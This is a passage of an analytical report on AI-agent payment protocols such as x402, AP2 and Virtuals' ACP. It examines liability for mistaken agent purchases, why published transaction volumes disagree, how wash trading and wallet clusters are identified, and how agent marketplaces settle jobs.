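The payments that the public can count carry the least information about human approval, and the clearest records of approval are private. Largely because of how the systems are designed, human involvement is almost invisible in blockchain data, while every purchase in Wallet appears to have a person behind it.

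### Who pays when an agent buys the wrong thing

A purchase contract made by an AI agent is probably valid. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that nearly every US state has adopted, allows "electronic agents" to form a contract even if no person reviewed the terms. It is much less clear who should bear the loss when the purchase is a mistake.

A shopper might tell an agent to buy running shoes for under $120, and the agent might order the wrong size. If the shopper approved that exact order with a fingerprint, the mistake looks like any other careless purchase. Card protections cover eligible disputes, such as those over defective items, but a wrong size isn't a defect.

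If the shopper approved only a budget, the signed mandate becomes important. If the agent spent $180, AP2's records would prove that it exceeded its permission, but they wouldn't determine whether the agent's developer, the merchant or the card issuer has to pay. A $110 purchase is harder to resolve if the agent obeyed every constraint but bought shoes that don't fit, because the mandate would show only that everyone followed the rules. AP2's documentation raises the question of who is accountable for an incorrect transaction. The protocol provides useful evidence for the dispute, but courts, legislators or the card networks have to set the rule for deciding it.

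A dishonest seller can describe one price in words and put another in the payment request. Ryan and colleagues therefore require clients to check that the amount is reasonable and the recipient is expected, and forbid them to rely on the description. When the client is a language-model agent, the model may have to decide what amount is reasonable, and its owner might discover an error only after the payment has been made.

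Until there are clearer rules, who bears a loss by default depends on the payment method. A card issuer can take money back from a merchant, so merchants bear much of the risk and have a reason to turn agents away. A settled x402 payment is effectively irreversible, as Wang and colleagues explain, so the buyer bears the risk. A three-cent loss is too small to justify legal action, but an agent stuck in a loop could make 10,000 such purchases and lose $300, and x402 itself has no rule to stop this.

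### Who governs the standards

Coinbase no longer presents x402 as its own project. Coinbase and Cloudflare were the original partners in the x402 Foundation, as InfoQ (2026) reported, and Coinbase contributed the protocol to the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts shared software projects. The organization maintains the common rules and code but doesn't approve individual payments. Version 2 of the protocol lets anyone add a blockchain, facilitator or payment model without changing the core, according to the x402 launch announcement.

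MPP is at an earlier stage. Employees of Tempo Labs and Stripe wrote it and submitted it as a draft to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. Anyone can submit a draft, and API Evangelist notes that the IETF hasn't adopted this one and that no working group is responsible for it. The current version expires in March 2027 unless it is renewed or replaced. Google leads AP2 and UCP, OpenAI and Stripe maintain ACP, and the card networks write the rules for their own schemes.

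The x402 Foundation could change its specification to require human sign-off, but existing wallets and servers could keep using the old version. A card network could impose such a requirement much more easily because every payment has to pass through it. x402 also has bottlenecks, since fifteen facilitators handle nearly all of its traffic and Circle can freeze USDC held in a particular wallet. These companies could interrupt much of the agent trade of 2026, whatever the standard permits.

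## Reported payment volumes and why they disagree

Published totals for x402 payments range from $15 million to $335 million, and the largest is the oldest. Cumulative totals can't fall, so the analysts can't all have counted the same thing. They differ in how they identify an x402 payment, which blockchains they include, and how much they exclude as wash trading (payments one party makes between accounts it controls).

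### The main totals

The $335 million figure comes from a December 2025 report by Artemis, which later worked with Visa. According to MEXC's *a16z and Artemis question hype around AI agent payments* (2026), the figure covered 92 million payments before any filtering.

*Who Pays the Agent?*, Harvey's report for the crypto trading firm Keyrock, counts $73 million across 176 million payments from May 2025 to April 2026. Keyrock produced the report with Coinbase, Tempo and Virtuals, which all have products in the field. Visa and Artemis counted $15.0 million across 109.6 million payments up to April 21, 2026, after removing the wash trading and test activity they could identify. The Defiant's *Visa's Sheffield Pegs Adjusted x402 Volume at $19M* updates that total to $19 million as of early August and attributes about 90% of the spending to roughly 4,000 wallets.

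Chainalysis counted payments on Base alone. *Coinbase's x402 Records 138.5M Transactions* (Ishtiaque, 2026) gives Chainalysis's exact figure. The $52.7 million that Hodge found on three blockchains came from 198.9 million payments.

| Source | Data up to | Blockchains | Filter | Payments | Value | Average payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artemis, in MEXC | December 2025 | Mostly Base | None | 92 million | $335 million | $3.64 |
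| Keyrock, in Harvey | April 2026 | x402 as a whole | None stated | 176 million | $73 million | $0.41 |
| Visa and Artemis | April 21, 2026 | Mostly Base, Solana and Polygon | Wash trading and tests removed | 109.6 million | $15.0 million | $0.14 |
| Visa and Artemis, in The Defiant | Early August 2026 | Mostly Base | Adjusted | Not given | $19 million | – |
| Hodge | September 2026 | Base, Solana, Polygon | Known facilitators only | 198.9 million | $52.7 million | $0.26 |
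| Chainalysis, in Ishtiaque | End of September 2026 | Base | None stated | 138.5 million | Not given | – |

The payment counts differ by a factor of about two and the dollar totals by a factor of 22. A few large payments explain most of this. Harvey puts the median payment between 1 and 10 cents, while Keyrock's average is 41 cents. On Base, payments above $1 made up 95% of the value, according to Chainalysis data in TFTC's *95% of Agentic Payment Value Now Flows Above $1, Chainalysis Data Shows* (2026). For example, if 99 payments are 2 cents each and one is $40, the average is 42 cents and the $40 payment makes up 95% of the total. An analyst who excluded that payment would reduce the count by 1% but the dollar total by 95%.

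### How analysts recognize a payment

Hodge started from a list of known facilitators. Another method is to search for the signed transfer authorization that x402 uses on Base and similar blockchains. Bitquery's *The x402 protocol moved $2.6 billion last month* (2026) did this on five blockchains and found $2.59 billion for August alone, far more than anyone else has reported for x402's whole history. But the signature standard is older than x402, and anyone can use it. About 88% of the money went through one contract on Arbitrum that moves USDC between blockchains. Without that contract, the month's total was $317 million, which still included transfers involving a trading venue on Polygon.

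The facilitator method can miss payments instead. Bitquery found that 20 wallets with a common source of funds relayed nine in ten payments on Base, but couldn't establish who ran the wallets. The address publicly labelled as Coinbase's facilitator settled nothing there in the same period, so anyone relying on that label would have found none of the traffic. Visa's live dashboard excludes unlabelled volume, so its figures depend on how complete the labels are.

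Labels can also imply more than the ledger shows. In its documentation *Agentic payments*, the data company Dune classifies these payments as business-to-business commerce with high confidence. Dune bases the classification on the protocol label, so a payment from a hobbyist's test script would receive it too.

The choice of blockchains matters most for the count. In Bitquery's August data, Base had 53% of the payments and 1.4% of the dollars, while Arbitrum had 2% of the payments and 90% of the dollars. Most published totals also omit the XRP Ledger, which had 8 million x402 payments in a single month, according to *AI Agents Made 8 Million Payments on the XRP Ledger* (Daodu, 2026). Bitquery counted 9.7 million on Base in August, so adding the XRP Ledger could nearly double a monthly count that covers only Base.

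### Artemis's filter

Artemis's filter looks for wallets that repeatedly pay themselves and for money that moves between addresses and returns to where it started. According to the crypto research firm Four Pillars, Artemis keeps the detailed rules secret so that projects can't design traffic to evade them, and it continues to revise the rules. Outsiders therefore can't reproduce the results.

The revisions seem to have changed past figures considerably. In December 2025, Artemis attributed 81% of the dollar volume to wash trading and similar activity. Removing 81% of $335 million leaves about $64 million, but the filtered total published four months later was $15.0 million. Unless the two reports defined x402 payments differently, the later filter must have removed at least $49 million that the earlier one left in. An assessor should take a whole time series from one version of the filter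 rather than combine totals published months apart.

The share of payments that Artemis discards has also moved around a lot:

- It was about 90% in x402's early days and somewhere in the 20s by about January 2026, according to Four Pillars.
- For all payments up to December 2025, it was about 48%.
- Over the 91 days to February 7, 2026, the daily share averaged 64% and peaked at 90%.
- In July 2026 it was about half, as reported by Vaughn (2026), in *Half of x402’s Transaction Volume Is Artificial*.

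These figures don't form a clean trend, since they cover overlapping periods and probably use different versions of the filter. But they suggest that the problem probably hadn't gone away by early 2026.

The filter can make mistakes in both directions. It can exclude a real customer, such as a script that buys the same data every hour, because regular payments look suspicious. It can also count payments that aren't real trade, as it appeared to do in late January 2026, when Artemis's count of real payments on Polygon jumped. Four Pillars found that 30 new wallets made 92% of Polygon's x402 payments in those two weeks. Almost all the payments were for exactly one cent and went to the same address, and the wallets nearly stopped paying at the same time, on February 1. They could have belonged to a company testing its product or to somebody inflating the numbers. In Bitquery's August data, the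 same address was still receiving one-cent payments, 5.7 million of them, worth about $57,000.

### The March 2026 dispute

On March 7, 2026, Bloomberg published an article on stablecoin companies that cited a volume figure from x402.org, the protocol's own website. Noah Levine, a partner at the venture capital firm a16z crypto, then compared volume figures from three sources that were supposed to cover the same 30 days. The website listed $24 million, the data company Allium just over $3 million, and Artemis about $1.6 million. Levine attributed the differences to immature measuring tools.

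The website's figure was probably out of date. In late July, Vaughn reported that x402.org was showing 75.41 million payments and $24 million for the "last 30 days". The site had shown the same dollar figure in March, and a live counter is unlikely to return to the same value four months later. (Vaughn's article appears to be machine-written, so the figures are worth checking against an archived copy of the site.) The payment count also looks too high for July. It works out to 2.5 million a day, but the busiest week of 2026 up to late August had 8.7 million payments, or 1.2 million a day, according to Cryptopolitan (2026). Daily payments did exceed two million in December 2025. If the site was still showing a month from around then, the largest gap in the dispute came mostly from comparing different months.

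The gap between Allium and Artemis is smaller and harder to explain. If Allium's filter was looser than Artemis's, that alone could account for a factor of two, but so could a different set of blockchains or facilitators.

### Checking a figure by division

Simple arithmetic exposes many of these problems, and the simplest check is to divide the money by the number of payments. Visa's page puts the average x402 payment at a "fraction of a cent," but $15.0 million divided by 109.6 million payments is about 14 cents. The page makes the same claim about MPP, which settled about $25,000 across roughly 115,000 payments in its first few weeks, an average of 22 cents. If x402's average were below one cent, 109.6 million payments would have moved less than $1.1 million. Visa may have meant a fraction of a dollar.

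The 14-cent average may also be wrong, because the dollar total and payment count behind it may not cover the same payments. Visa describes both as filtered, but Artemis's filtered monthly series, given in CryptoSlate's *Tiny x402 payments expose the approval gap holding AI agents back*, peaks at 4.85 million payments in December 2025. Twelve months at that peak would total only 58 million, which is less than Visa's count. Either Artemis tightened its filter after April, or Visa paired a filtered dollar total with a mostly unfiltered count. If Visa mixed the two, the true average would be at least 26 cents.

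The dollar figures are more consistent. Filtered volume rose from $15.0 million in late April to $19 million in early August, a little over $1 million a month, which is close to the $1.19 million in CryptoSlate's series for May. CryptoSlate gives an average payment of 52 cents for that month, but $1.19 million divided by 2.89 million payments is 41 cents.

Running totals also conflict when put in date order. In October 2026, FintecDaily's *1.38 亿笔链上支付之后，AI Agent 到底在买什么？* (2026) reported 165 million x402 payments across all blockchains, but Keyrock had already counted 176 million in April. A running total cannot fall, so the October figure was either old or narrower than it looked.

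### Chainalysis's case that use is maturing

Chainalysis bases its optimism on wallet behavior as well as on the total. In late 2025, Grigera Naón reports, the median wallet made its first payment 73 days after its first deposit. By the third quarter of 2026, the gap had fallen to 18 minutes. About two-thirds of new wallets now spend within an hour. Around 90% of "qualifying active wallets" received another deposit within 30 days, up from 71% a year earlier, and Chainalysis takes this as a sign that developers are paying for continuing work rather than one-off experiments. The small size of the payments, 87% of them under 10 cents, fits software that buys data and computing as it needs them. FintecDaily adds that the largest category was inference, or payments to run an AI model.

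This is reasonable evidence that people now set up wallets specifically to make such payments. Many of the first users probably already had a crypto wallet and tried x402 with it months later, which would explain the 73 days. But someone inflating the numbers would also create a wallet, fund it and start spending within minutes. A wallet used by a scheduled script also needs topping up as much as one used by an agent.

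The 90% also depends on which wallets qualify. There seems to be a small, steady core of users. ASPERN's *Agent-rail traffic, day by day*, a tracker that since October 28 has counted only payments it can show to be x402, found that about half of the 39,843 addresses that had ever paid did so only once, while 446 addresses made 87% of the payments. The pattern looks similar among sellers. Bitquery found that fewer than 6% of July's sellers on Base took any payment in August, but about three-quarters of the 1,300 or so with at least ten payments in July kept trading.

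The recent count doesn't yet show the exponential growth that Eric Jardine forecasts. x402 passed 100 million payments in less than a year, according to TFTC's account of Chainalysis's June report, an average of more than 8 million a month. If that milestone was for Base, the next 38.5 million payments took roughly five months, a slightly slower pace. A burst of speculative token launches in late 2025 inflated the early numbers, so ordinary use could have been growing even though the total was flat. Artemis's filtered count offers some support for this. It rose 12.5-fold between February and May 2026, but from a very low point, and was still 40% below December's peak.

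The dollar value of payments has grown less than their number. Cryptopolitan reports an increase from under 1 million payments a week in March to a record 8.7 million in the week of August 17, but that week's payments totaled only $367,950. At that rate, 30 days of payments would total about $1.6 million, the same as Artemis's figure for March. The comparison is rough because the two sources may filter payments differently. Still, if total spending stays level while the number of payments rises, agents or scripts are making more payments of smaller average value.

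### Payments outside the public ledgers

The totals above leave out most of what agents spend through other protocols. MPP's published figures are minimums because, according to CryptoSlate, some of its payments go through cards and other channels that Artemis can't track on a blockchain. Total volumes for AP2, ACP and agent-specific card tokens are rarely disclosed.

The best available comparison is Stripe, which handled $20 million in agent-placed orders in the four days from Black Friday to Cyber Monday 2026. That is more than x402 had carried in 15 months by Artemis's filtered count. Hardly any of those orders were trade between agents, but they show that x402's volume is a poor proxy for how much money people have let agents spend.

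## Separating independent agent purchases from manufactured and scripted ones

After filtering out wash trading, researchers still have to determine whether the buyer and seller had different owners and whether an agent or an ordinary script made the purchase. In *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026) examined ownership by sorting nine months of x402 payments according to whether the money left the payer's own group of wallets. Hodge, in the TRM Labs analysis, tried to distinguish agents from scripts. Both found far less trade than the headline totals suggest, but neither could estimate the amount to within a factor of ten.

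### Why the usual fraud signals fail

Investigators who look for fake trading on crypto exchanges have a well-tested list of signs that ordinary human customers rarely show. Fake traders use bots, trade at regular intervals and repeat the same round amounts. They also spread their activity over many wallets that get their money from one source and deal mostly with each other.

An agent making genuine purchases may show nearly all the patterns that suggest manufactured trading. Because it is a program, it can work at regular intervals and at any hour. If an API charges a tenth of a cent per request, the agent's payments will be thousands of identical tiny amounts. A company that runs wallets for its customers' agents may top them all up from one account, so a hundred customers show the same funding pattern as one person with a hundred fake wallets. There is also no market price to compare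 a suspicious payment with. Even the label "x402" is an inference, because an x402 payment looks on the blockchain like any other USDC transfer made with a signed authorization, as Xiong and colleagues point out.

Ling and colleagues argue that where the money ends up is one sign of manufactured purchases that still works. A facilitator passes the buyer's money to the seller and never sends it back, so a seller that returns its takings to whoever funded its buyers has added a step that an ordinary sale doesn't need. Perfectly regular timing is still weak evidence, because real demand usually varies, but a legitimate scheduled job can be just as regular.

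### Identifying the payments and grouping the wallets

The study covers the Base blockchain for 280 days, from September 17, 2025 to June 23, 2026. It counts a transfer as x402 only if the transfer used a signed USDC authorization and one of 30 known facilitators submitted it.

Either condition alone gives a useless total. Counting every signed authorization produces $772 million, much of it unrelated to x402. Counting every USDC transfer from any address that ever submitted such an authorization produces $42.3 billion, because those addresses also move money for other businesses. The two conditions together leave 136.7 million payments worth $44.1 million. (Ling and colleagues counted Solana separately with a cruder rule, so the figures below are for Base only.)

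They then looked for wallets that belonged together. For each large seller, they traced where its buyers' money came from. If it came from a single address that funded almost nobody else, they put the funder, the buyers and the seller in one cluster. They also linked batches of wallets whose addresses shared an unusual ending, because that is very unlikely unless someone generated them together. They didn't count money from an exchange as a link, because exchanges fund huge numbers of unrelated customers.

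The market looks much narrower when wallets are grouped into clusters. Half of all payments come from the 112 busiest wallets, but after grouping, just three clusters account for half.

### Fictitious, internal and unattributed payments

Ling and colleagues sorted the payments into three tiers:

- **Fictitious:** a wallet paid itself, or the payment took place in a cluster that no money ever left.
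- **Internal:** the buyer and seller were in the same cluster, but at least a little money left it.
- **Unattributed:** the money went to someone outside the payer's cluster, or the payer had no known cluster.

| Tier | Payments | Share of payments | Value | Share of value | Average payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious | 29.0 million | 21.20% | $23.9 million | 54.08% | $0.82 |
| Internal | 87.2 million | 63.78% | $7.4 million | 16.82% | $0.09 |
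| Unattributed | 20.5 million | 15.02% | $12.8 million | 29.09% | $0.63 |

Three wallets made almost all of the fictitious payments. In November 2025 they paid themselves about 27 million times, and all three stopped within two seconds of each other. These self-payments also explain why the fictitious tier holds more than half of the value. A wallet with one dollar can pay itself that dollar 20 million times and add $20 million to the total, so dollar volume is no harder to inflate than the number of payments.

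By this method, independent trade was worth between $187,861 and $20.3 million over 280 days, or about $670 to $72,000 a day. The upper figure combines the internal and unattributed tiers, which together are everything Ling and colleagues couldn't show to be fictitious. The lower figure includes only the part of the unattributed tier that went to services listed in Coinbase's public catalogue.

The lower figure could be too high because, as the paper acknowledges, a payer that looks unrelated to a seller may still belong to the same owner. It could also be much too low, because it excludes legitimate sellers that never joined Coinbase's catalogue. The upper figure is generous but not absurd, since some internal payments may have real customers behind them.

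The clusters seem fairly reliable. Fictitious and internal payments make up 85% of all payments by number, and that share would still be 72% if every internal cluster identified by only one kind of evidence had been misclassified.

Ling and colleagues also tried to judge the 457,400 wallets in the unattributed tier by their behavior. Seven annotators labelled a sample of 500 wallets, and models trained on the labels flagged 88% of the unattributed wallets as behaving like manufactured ones. This result deserves little weight because the annotators saw behavior that honest agents and fakes share, and the models would have learned any prejudice the annotators had against machine-like customers. The paper leaves the 88% out of its main estimates for the same reason.

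The time of day is more informative. Payers of catalogue services outside the clusters had a strong daily rhythm, with a median score of 0.79 on a scale where 0 means equally active at all hours. The score was 0.12 for payers in the internal clusters and 0.08 for the fictitious ones. The most plausible real customers in the data seem to follow a working day, which suggests that people were starting the tasks. But companies that trade around the clock, as predicted in the production web story, would look fake on this test.

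### One operator's loop

The largest cluster centers on an operator called lnpay. A funding wallet started with $10,000 in USDC and sent $40 or $50 to each of 337 other wallets. Those wallets made 31.6 million payments to lnpay's receiving address, 23% of all x402 payments in the study. The payments came to $415,765, or about 1.3 cents each. The receiving address then sent $408,848, just over 98%, back to the funding wallet.

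The 337 wallets also paid each other. They received about $1.26 million through x402, of which only $314 came from outside the group. Largely the same money must have circulated among them many times.

The loop looks like somebody inflating a count, but it could also be a billing system. Ling and colleagues cite AIsa's payment gateway as lnpay's product page. AIsa sells agents access to APIs for $0.00044 to $0.12 a request, and the loop's average payment falls within that range. Suppose AIsa's customers paid in advance by card and the company ran wallets on their behalf. Each request would trigger a small payment from a wallet to the company, which would later return the money to its own funds and reuse it. The requests would be real, but the payments on the blockchain would only be the company's internal bookkeeping.

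Ling and colleagues therefore classify the payments as internal and make no claim about lnpay's intentions. Whatever lnpay intended, 31.6 million payments aren't evidence of 337 independent customers, let alone 337 automated companies.

### Payment counts as a target

Inflating an x402 count takes very little money, because the payments can return to their sender and the facilitator usually covers the network fee. Ling and colleagues estimate that reproducing all 136.7 million payments would cost $355,583 in network fees, about a quarter of a cent each.

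Even that estimate is probably too high. It relies on 39 receipts from a single period. A second estimate in the paper, using 612 receipts spread across facilitators and months, comes to $142,996. The average fee implied by Wang and colleagues' figures for Base and Solana would give about $232,000. On any of these estimates, producing the number that many people cite as proof of an agent economy would cost a few hundred thousand dollars, with the facilitators paying most of it.

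Some people also have reasons to want a high count. The public index x402scan ranks services by completed payments, and some crypto tokens are marketed on traffic. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one when people gain from raising it.

The number of daily payments dropped by about 684,000 after Coinbase, the largest facilitator, began charging for each settlement on January 1, 2026. Some large operators were winding down at around the same time, so the fee may not have caused the whole drop.

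The number of sellers is just as easy to inflate. Coinbase's catalogue listed 25,163 paid resources on Base in June 2026, but they shared only 811 receiving addresses. Two operators had produced 77% of the listings from templates and earned about $2,234 from them. Only 249 of the 811 addresses had ever earned $10 or more.

Ramji, Zeng and colleagues (2026), who work at Circle, the issuer of USDC, estimated in *Anduin* how much it would cost to push a fake seller up the usage rankings. In their test, $310 in network fees put the seller among the 25 most used, and $848 put it in the top ten. They assumed a fee of 1.7 cents per payment, ten times the average Wang and colleagues reported, so the attack could cost about a tenth as much on a cheap blockchain.

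The proposed defense rates a seller by following payments outward from sellers the buyer already uses. If other customers of those sellers also pay a new one, the new seller's rating rises. A faker can still create thousands of wallets, but must spend real money at honest businesses before those wallets have any influence. In the test, reaching first place for all 813 buyers cost $8,259 under this system, a fifth of everything those buyers had spent, compared with $358 under an ordinary "customers also bought" rule. An assessor could apply the same principle by giving little weight to a group of wallets that has never paid anyone outside the group.

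### The shape of the payment network

Ling and colleagues also drew the payments as a network, with a link from each payer to each recipient. The network has 536,690 addresses and 718,668 links. It looks like a collection of separate stars, each with a receiving address in the middle and many payers around it. The 20 largest stars account for 93% of payments, and the leading recipients have almost no payers in common.

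In a production web, by contrast, companies would both buy and sell, so money that reached one company would go on to others. In Alexander's example, the steel company and the mining-robot company pay each other. Companies would also share suppliers, which would connect the stars.

One measure of this is reciprocity, or how often a link from A to B comes with a link from B to A. Ling and colleagues use a formula from Garlaschelli and Loffredo, in *Patterns of link reciprocity in directed networks*:

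ρ = (r − a) / (1 − a)

Here r is the share of links that run both ways, and a is the share of all possible links that exist. Subtracting a corrects for two-way links that would arise by chance. A network in which every link runs both ways scores 1, and a random one scores 0. The x402 network scores 0.025, so about 18,000 of its 718,668 links are matched by a link in the opposite direction.

This low reciprocity is weak evidence that x402 differs from an ordinary economy, because it may be normal for trade between companies. A bakery buys flour from a mill, for example, but the mill rarely buys bread from the bakery. Garlaschelli and Loffredo found higher values, from 0.68 to 0.95, but they measured trade between countries.

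Other features, such as the number of links per participant, distinguish the x402 network from networks of firms much better. Astuti and Piras (2026), in *Italian Business-to-Business Invoicing Data*, mapped invoices among 1.6 million Italian firms and found an average of 36 links per firm. Bacilieri, Borsos and colleagues, in *Firm-level production networks*, put the average at around 40 trading partners in countries with complete records. The x402 network has 1.3 links per address. The gap is very large, though some of it is artificial because an operator with 337 wallets appears as 337 addresses.

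The best comparison is probably the strongly connected core, the set of firms in which every member can reach every other by following the links in their direction. It contains 60% of firms in Italy but is nearly empty in the x402 network.

Ling and colleagues conclude from this that almost no money moves onward from one seller to another. Their evidence doesn't quite show this, because a one-way supply chain would also leave the core empty. They also report that 20% of payments went to recipients that never paid anyone through x402. The other 80% isn't evidence of onward trade, because it includes payments to any recipient that made even one outgoing payment, including a payment to itself. A more direct test would measure how much of their x402 income sellers spend on other independent sellers.

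The one exception to the star pattern is a small group of 94 addresses, each linked to at least 58 others in the group. Some of them must both buy and sell, because if each did only one, the group would need at least 58 buyers and 58 sellers, or 116 addresses. This is the closest thing in the data to machines trading among themselves. But the addresses could easily all belong to one operator, since lnpay's wallets also paid each other, so an assessor should find out who owns them before drawing any conclusions.

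The paper warns that the star shape doesn't prove the payments are fake. A legitimate business that bills many customers for API requests would produce the same pattern, much as a map of household electricity payments would show a few utilities surrounded by their customers. The map of x402 payments also leaves out anything a seller buys by card or bank transfer. If a data company took all its income through x402 but paid for its servers by credit card, the map wouldn't show its suppliers.

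The shape therefore shows that x402 didn't carry a web of companies supplying each other during those nine months, whether or not the individual payments were fraudulent. It is weaker evidence about the fraud itself.

### More payments from fewer payers

In late 2025, the number of payments rose while the number of payers fell. If adoption were spreading, both should have grown.

| Month | Payers | Payments per payer | Payments |
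|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 175,234 | 23 | about 4 million |
| November 2025 | 118,764 | 541 | 64.3 million |
| December 2025 | 46,791 | 920 | 43.0 million |
| January 2026 | 14,581 | 832 | about 12 million |

Most of the big jumps had an identifiable cause, rarely new demand for services. October's rise began with the launch of PING, a speculative token that people could create by making x402 payments. The largest jump, in November, came from the three wallets starting to pay themselves. A rise in June 2026 came from one payer and one recipient. When x402's developers announced version 2 in December, the daily count didn't visibly change.

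The study ends in June, and later growth could be healthier. Ramji and colleagues have data up to late August 2026, covering 66.1 million payments worth $6.1 million on 16 blockchains, excluding self-payments. Of the 136,646 buyers they found in the 90 days to June 21, only 3,656 (under 3%) paid anyone in the next 30 days. Only 3,649 sellers had at least two buyers.

The low return rate is hard to reconcile with Chainalysis's finding that 90% of "qualifying active wallets" were topped up within 30 days, unless that group excluded most of the people who tried x402 once. The rate could also understate repeat use, because a developer who gives an agent a new wallet for each task would look like a series of one-time customers.

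Public counts may also become less complete. Circle now offers a service that settles many x402 payments in one batch, which affects the count in much the same way as MPP's sessions. AIsa says it uses this service for its API sales.

### TRM's estimate of the agent share

Hodge started with $52.7 million of payments on Base, Solana and Polygon, then excluded wallets that paid themselves, bulk flows from only one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten different buyers. That left $25.6 million of likely commerce.

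The screens are probably too lenient towards large operators. They removed about $27.1 million in total, and Ling and colleagues' fictitious tier on Base alone was worth $23.9 million, so most of the reduction must have come from wallets paying themselves. A fleet like lnpay's would easily pass the ten-buyer screen because it looks like 337 customers, while a new seller with nine real customers would fail.

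Hodge then applied two tests to the $25.6 million. The permissive test counts a payer as an agent if its payments averaged less than a dollar and varied in amount. Agents account for 7.5% of the total under this test, or about $1.9 million. The strict test also requires that the pattern last for months and that the payer either appear in a public register of agents or have paid more than one seller. This reduces the agents' share to 0.6%, or about $154,000.

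Spread over the 16 months from May 2025 to September 2026, those totals average roughly $120,000 and $9,600 a month. Hodge separately puts agents' spending in 2026 at $5,000 to $11,000 a month, which matches only the lower average, from the strict test, and is therefore at the bottom of the range.

Both tests rest on the assumption that varied prices indicate an agent. Hodge reasons that an agent explores different services, whereas a script repeatedly pays the same price for the same thing.

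The assumption misses agents that use a single service, and it can also let in buyers that explore nothing, such as a wallet found by Bitquery. That wallet made 13.2 million payments on Base in 52 days, about three per second, at 183,820 different prices. All of them went to the same seller, so the buyer clearly wasn't exploring the market. The prices more likely varied because the seller charged by usage, so that longer requests cost more. Hodge's screen for bulk flows may have caught this wallet, but a similar seller with ten or more such customers would pass, and so would its customers under the permissive test.

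Prices can therefore vary because of how the seller charges, whatever kind of program is buying. A script that works through a list of ten services will also pay ten different prices, while an agent that chooses among sellers who all charge one cent will look like a script. The strict test's requirement of more than one seller helps exclude scripts that pay varying prices because a single seller charges by usage, but it doesn't exclude scripts that work through a list of services from different sellers.

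Purchases that respond to events would be better evidence of independent buying, such as a wallet changing sellers after a price rise or a run of bad results. But a programmer can also write a script that switches to a backup supplier, so a reliable answer would probably need the buyer's records of what the model decided.

Hodge's strict test gives $154,000, close to Ling and colleagues' lower figure of $187,861, but mostly by coincidence, because a purchase could easily pass one test and fail the other. Ling and colleagues checked whether the money reached an independent, listed seller, without trying to separate agents from scripts. Hodge looked at how the buyer behaved and didn't group wallets by funder.

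Neither study checked whether an agent was making decisions for the seller, so the amount of strict agent-to-agent trade must be smaller still. The catalogue also suggests there was little bargaining. Only 259 of its 25,411 listings offered a payment option that lets the final price vary with use, and the 11 addresses offering it on Base had earned at most $1,041 in total. Almost all the other listings had a fixed price.

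## Marketplaces where agents hire other agents

A few marketplaces are built for agents to hire each other, and they come closer to strict agent-to-agent trade than ordinary x402 purchases do. The best documented are the Mech Marketplace, run by the crypto project Olas, and the Agent Commerce Protocol (ACP), from another crypto project, Virtuals. Virtuals' ACP is different from OpenAI and Stripe's Agentic Commerce Protocol, which connects a chatbot to a shop's checkout. Experimental markets such as Anthropic's *Project Deal* have also put agents on both sides of a trade, but Olas and Virtuals run theirs as businesses.

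### A job on Olas

Olas calls its sellers "Mechs". According to Olas, an agent sends a request to a Mech, which works on it using language models, outside data and other tools, then delivers the result. In one of Olas's examples, an agent that bets on prediction markets but can't forecast buys a probability estimate from a forecasting Mech.

When the marketplace opened in February 2025, Olas (2025) already claimed more than 2 million agent-to-agent transactions. By late 2026, ASPERN had counted 3.44 million paid requests and only 100 suppliers, an average of about 34,000 requests per supplier. ASPERN gives no total dollar value for these requests.

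Some of these requests may fail the strict test, because a Mech that charges a fixed price and accepts every request decides nothing about the sale, and some Mechs may share an owner with the agents that hire them.

### A job on Virtuals' ACP

ACP gives the seller more to decide. The rules appear in a draft standard that Virtuals staff helped to write, which Crapis, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *ERC-8183*, set out in detail. If the newsletter agent from earlier sections hired a research agent for $2, the job would go like this:

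1. The newsletter's agent, the client, creates a job with a description, an expiry time and an evaluator who will judge the work. It can name the research agent as the provider immediately or collect bids first.
2. Either agent can propose a price, and they settle on $2.
3. The client pays $2 into escrow on the blockchain.
4. The research agent does the work and submits a reference to it, such as a digital fingerprint of the finished report.
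5. The evaluator accepts or rejects the work. Acceptance releases the $2 to the research agent, minus any platform fee, and rejection returns it to the client.
6. If the job expires before the evaluator decides, the client gets a refund.

The evaluator is the weak point. The standard lets a client evaluate its own job, so a dishonest client could take the research, reject it and recover the $2. Evaluators also have no way to abstain. In the public discussion of *ERC-8183*, one participant cited a job that an evaluator had marked complete despite reporting insufficient confidence.

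If the client pays by x402, only step 3 is an x402 payment. Xiong and colleagues found that the money goes to a single escrow address shared by all ACP jobs on Base, and that the later payment to the provider is an ordinary transfer. On Ling and colleagues' network map, such jobs would look like many customers paying one seller, and the agents that did the work would be missing. A star shape on that map can therefore hide some trade between agents.

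### How much business the marketplaces do

ASPERN counted 413,569 agent-to-agent jobs on Base, with about $1.0 million settled between agents. Virtuals' own figures are much larger. Its dashboard shows about 2.5 million completed jobs, for which agents earned roughly $4.5 million, according to *Virtuals Got Robinhood's Traffic and Kept Almost None of It*. *Virtuals Protocol* (Farrell, 2026), a report that Virtuals paid for, gives the same dollar total for June 2026.

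ASPERN therefore records about a sixth of the dashboard's jobs and less than a quarter of the money. The choice of blockchain can't explain much of this gap, because *Virtuals Protocol's $479M AGDP* (Noda, 2026) puts more than 90% of Virtuals' activity on Base. ASPERN describes its sources only as public blockchain and marketplace data, so it may cover a shorter period or only some of ACP's contracts. The average job is worth $2.42 in ASPERN's data and $1.80 on the dashboard, which would be consistent with ASPERN covering part of the same trade.

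Farrell also reports that completed jobs peaked near 414,000 in January 2026, almost exactly ASPERN's all-time total. The match is probably a coincidence, but readers could mistake it for agreement between the sources.

A small number of users account for all these jobs. ACP's daily users reached a record of about 1,321 in March, according to Farrell. If the January peak is a monthly total, users bought more than 13,000 jobs a day, or at least ten each on average. Activity then fell in the second quarter along with the wider crypto market, which suggests that much of the demand came from people and programs already involved in crypto.

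Virtuals prefers a different measure, "agentic GDP", which it put at $479 million in February 2026. That is about $270 for each of the 1.77 million jobs the network had completed by then, or 150 times what agents earned from a typical job. The figure probably includes money that agents handled but did not earn. *ERC-8183* describes jobs in which a client gives an agent tokens to exchange and pays a separate fee for the service. If an agent exchanges $1,000 and charges $1, it has sold $1 of work. Noda considers the $479 million inflated but still meaningful evidence of demand. The $4.5 million is a better starting point for estimating agent-to-agent trade on ACP, though it too includes any jobs that owners bought from themselves.

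### Token rewards and jobs nobody needs

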